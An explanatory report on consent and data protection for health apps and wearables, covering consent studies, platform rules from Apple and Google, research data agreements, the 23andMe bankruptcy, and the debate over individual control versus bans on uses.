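Many health apps don't ask for consent when they open. *Bad Diagnosis* (Myers, De Carli and colleagues, 2026) checked the first screen of 10,688 free Android health apps, collected in spring 2024, for a consent request. It reports that nearly 93% had none, although its regional figures imply about 97%. Some apps may ask later, for example when the user creates an account, so the share that never asks may be lower. The study found 253 requests, of which 152 simply linked to the privacy policy. About one in 14 of the apps that asked collected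 identifiers, such as the phone's advertising identifier, that the request had not mentioned.

People in the US have become somewhat less willing to share wearable data with clinicians as use of the devices has grown. *Everyone says they want to share wearable data with doctors* (McNeal, 2026) reports on a survey of 17,395 people in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Wearable use rose from 30.2% to 41.1%, while willingness to share the data with clinicians fell from 81.3% to 78.7% and then 73.4%. The share who had shared data with a clinician in the past year rose from 14.2% to 19.2%.

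People may not have changed their minds, since those who bought a device later may have been more cautious from the start. The willingness figures appear to cover only wearable users. If so, the share of all adults who used a wearable and would share its data rose from about 25% to 30%. The figures also concern sharing with clinicians, whom people tend to trust, so they are weak evidence of willingness to share with an insurer or employer.

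### Finer choices and regular renewal

One proposal is to ask for consent to share each kind of data separately. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) recommends letting research participants choose which platforms, data types and periods to share. Android already does part of this. According to Google's *Permissions and APIs that Access Sensitive Information*, apps built for Android 16 or later must request access to heart rate, blood oxygen and skin temperature separately.

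These permissions cover measurements but not inferences. A person can refuse to share their weight, but Google's SensorFM model could estimate body-mass index fairly well from other watch data. A request that read "this app may estimate whether you are pregnant" would be more informative, but the developer may not know what a future model will be able to estimate.

Another proposal is dynamic consent, which researchers first developed for biobanks, collections of human samples that many studies reuse. *Introducing dynamic consent for improved trust and privacy in research* describes a system in which researchers tell participants about each new use of their data, and participants can agree, change their preferences or withdraw. This would deal with unforeseen uses as long as people keep answering. Suppose a watch owner links five apps, and each asks about three purposes for each of six kinds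 of data. The owner would have to make 90 choices, or 360 a year if consent has to be renewed every three months.

In *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention*, Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues (2026) had seven heart patients aged 55 to 74 try a one-screen consent form and a longer version that let them decide which recipient got which data. Most preferred the longer version, but there was no significant difference in workload, willingness to share or how much control patients felt they had. Their average rating for control was lower with the longer version, at 4.9 out of 7 compared with 5.6. With only seven patients, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the two versions work equally well.

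The patients wanted detailed control mainly over recipients they distrusted, such as insurers and policymakers, and were happy to decide quickly about doctors and researchers. One patient called health data a "gold mine for insurance". But the study's consent forms left out insurance, to match the European Health Data Space, so the study did not test more detailed consent where patients might have valued it most.

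Passive collection is also easy to forget. *The Google Health Digital Well-Being Study*, a plan for a phone-sensing study, therefore includes a quiz before people can join and a daily reminder that they are enrolled, which is more than most commercial apps do. The plan does not test whether the reminders lead anyone to reconsider taking part.

Some proposals would let people pause collection or delete what a company already has. But an insurance customer who pauses collection loses points, and a gap in the record can be a clue about behaviour. Deletion works best before the data have spread. *Building the foundations for global data banking in digital phenotyping* warns that a person's data may be difficult to remove from a trained model. It suggests a compromise that combines broad initial consent with some features of dynamic consent, because asking again for every study may tire people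 out.

### What a panel of experts agreed on

*Ethical Development of Digital Phenotyping Tools for Mental Health Applications* (Martinez-Martin, Greely and Cho, 2021) reports a Delphi study that looked for agreement on how to develop such tools in the United States. In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously and see a summary of the group's views between rounds. The researchers invited 28 people, interviewed 24 and ended with 17 in the final vote. Seven of the 17 had expertise in law or ethics, six in psychiatry or therapy and five in computer science, with some counted twice. Only two were included because they had a mental illness themselves.

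The panel rated each recommendation for necessity and feasibility. The researchers called agreement strong at 80%, which took 14 of the 17 voters, and moderate at 70%, which took 12. The table shows some of the results.

| Recommendation | Necessary | Feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Get consent when collecting personal data | Strong | Moderate |
| Explain the data, possible inferences and recipients in language an 11-year-old could read | Strong | Moderate |
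| Share identifying data only with consent | Strong | Strong |
| Let people opt out of sharing with third parties | Strong | Moderate |
| Allow sharing of non-identifying raw data without consent | Strong | Strong |
| Check periodically whether raw data can identify people | Moderate | Moderate |

The fifth recommendation passed easily, but panel members disagreed about it in their comments. One wrote that raw data can't be "non-identifying" and that consent should be the norm. Another thought a trusted organisation could analyse de-identified data without consent if it told the public what it was doing. Later research on identifying people from how they walk supports the first member's claim about raw data more strongly for small groups than for large ones. If the first member is right, the exception for non-identifying data could cover very little data, or companies could use it to avoid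 asking for consent.

Several members also objected that the proposed continual review of the tools would be too burdensome. The panel did not set consent requirements for consumer apps because there was so little regulation to build on. Its recommendations are therefore most relevant to clinics, where patients already have more protection.

### What Apple and Google forbid

Apple and Google can set conditions for any app that requests health data from a phone. Apple has done so since 2014, when it barred developers from selling data from its health store to advertising platforms or data brokers (Engadget, 2014). The table compares the current rules in Apple's *App Review Guidelines* with Google's rules for Android health data.

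| Use | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Insurance | An insurer's own app may use the data to lower a customer's premium | Forbidden for deciding eligibility; reward apps allowed |
| Employment | Not named in the health rules | Forbidden for judging suitability; workplace wellness apps allowed |
| Lending | Not named in the health rules | Forbidden |
| Health research | Allowed with permission | Allowed with consent |

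Google lists no exception for people who consent to the forbidden uses. It added the explicit bans on deciding employment and insurance eligibility in 2026, according to its notice to developers. But a ban on deciding "eligibility" may not cover the price of insurance, and Google approves apps that pay people for healthy habits, so an app could probably still support a discount like Vitality's.

Apple and Google enforce their own rules, mainly by removing apps from their stores. In 2018 Apple told Facebook that its Onavo app, which recorded how people used their phones, broke Apple's data rules, and Facebook withdrew it. But since 2016 Facebook had also been paying people, including teenagers, to install a similar app outside the App Store. After journalists exposed this in January 2019, Apple revoked the certificate Facebook used to distribute the app. Apple could enforce its rules against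 one of the world's largest companies, but it acted on the second app only after outsiders found the problem. The removal of 93 loan apps from Google's store also followed a report by researchers.

The rules also cover only data that an app gets through the phone's system. They don't cover sleep records that a ring maker sends from its servers directly to an insurer, because those records never pass through Apple's or Google's health store. The threat of removal also does little to deter a company that is closing down and no longer needs an app.

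### Agreements and certificates for research data

A data use agreement is a contract in which the recipient of a research dataset promises to use it only for a stated purpose. The recipient usually also promises not to identify anyone or pass the data on. The organisation that supplied the data can enforce the agreement by cutting off access or going to court. The people described in the data are not parties to the contract, so they generally can't enforce it.

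The terms may also allow uses that participants did not expect. In 2023 the Observer, a British newspaper, reported that UK Biobank had shared data with several companies linked to the insurance industry, although it had earlier said publicly that insurers would not get any. UK Biobank defended the projects as health research of the kind its volunteers had agreed to. The data had no names, so an insurer could not simply look up a volunteer and raise their premium. But it could use the volunteers' data to work out what to charge other people, as Munich Re's study of steps and deaths shows.

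If a company that received research data is sold, its agreement with the data supplier typically prohibits the buyer from taking over the data without the supplier's permission. To enforce this, the supplier has to find out about the sale and act. No well-known bankruptcy case appears to have tested such an agreement.

US certificates of confidentiality give stronger protection because they rest on a federal statute. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issues them automatically for research it funds that collects identifiable, sensitive information, and other researchers can apply for them. Researchers with a certificate must refuse to hand over such information for a court case, even under a subpoena, unless the participant consents. They also can't give it to anyone unconnected with the research, except in cases such as legally required reports of infectious disease. All of Us, which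 collects Fitbit data, has a certificate.

New York's highest court upheld an early form of this protection in 1973. A witness to a killing thought she had seen the gunman at a methadone clinic, and prosecutors demanded photographs of patients. The clinic's director, Robert Newman, refused and was held in contempt of court, but the high court ruled in his favour.

NIH can withdraw funding from researchers who break the rules, but in a lawsuit the researchers must assert the protection themselves. The duty of confidentiality applies permanently to every copy of the research data, so it should also bind a buyer after a sale or bankruptcy, though no prominent case has tested this. It does not cover the separate copy on a smartwatch maker's servers or stop an insurer from asking the participant for the same data.

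### When the company is sold

Ordinary companies hold most health-sensing data, and their privacy policies usually allow the data to pass to whoever buys the company. Google's policy for Android's health data store is stricter, requiring explicit consent before user data pass to another company in a merger or acquisition. Google can enforce that condition much more easily against an app that stays in its app store than against one that has shut down.

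Google bought Fitbit in 2021. To get the European Commission's approval, it promised that for ten years it would not use health data from Fitbit users in the European Economic Area for its advertising. The Commission can enforce this promise and extend it by up to ten more years. Individual users could not have negotiated this limit, but it is temporary and covers only advertising.

In a US bankruptcy, a company's customer data can be sold to help repay creditors. If a sale would break the company's privacy policy, the court must normally appoint an independent ombudsman to examine the sale. The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025 with data on about 15 million customers. Its privacy policy allowed a transfer in bankruptcy, but more than two dozen states went to court to argue that the company needed each customer's explicit consent.

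In June 2025 the judge approved a $305 million sale to a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki. The buyer promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. About 15% of customers had already asked for deletion. The company's privacy promises survived partly because of who won the auction and what the buyer agreed to. Customers of a bankrupt smart-ring maker could have fewer safeguards, because many of the states' objections relied on laws specific to genetic data.

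### More control, or fewer permitted uses?

Reformers disagree about what to do when consent works badly. Some want to give individuals more control. Kilgallon argues that people should be able to have their health data deleted at any time and for any reason, and that their consent should depend on how an organisation intends to use the data. Others would ban certain uses even with the person's consent, as the European Health Data Space does for the data it releases.

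The best argument for letting people control their data is that they want different things. A runner may gladly exchange step counts for cheaper life insurance, while a neighbour may find the idea intolerable. A ban would apply to both and deny the runner the discount. Legislators would also have to predict which uses will be harmful, and could prohibit useful ones by mistake. In a 2013 article, the legal scholar Daniel Solove argued that people can't manage their privacy across so many organisations, but also that overriding their choices can deny them the freedom to make a bargain they want.

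Supporters of bans can reply that the runner's choice also affects the neighbour, whose price can rise as healthier customers leave the shared pool. A consent form that helped the runner understand the bargain still wouldn't protect the neighbour. Consent is also a poor safeguard when refusing could upset an employer. A ban spares people from having to refuse, and it works even if nobody reads the terms. One of the heart patients wanted a ban for government agencies, saying they "simply shouldn't have access to health data".

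A ban still has to be enforced, and a company may hide a forbidden use or redesign it as a reward. A ban also protects people only from the uses legislators thought to list. Control over the data can protect them from unlisted uses, including those nobody has invented yet.

The case for each approach depends largely on what happens to people who refuse. Someone who declines to join a sleep study loses little, so consent can work reasonably well for such studies, especially with a certificate of confidentiality. Someone who declines an insurer's or employer's offer may pay more because others accepted, and a better consent form would not prevent that.
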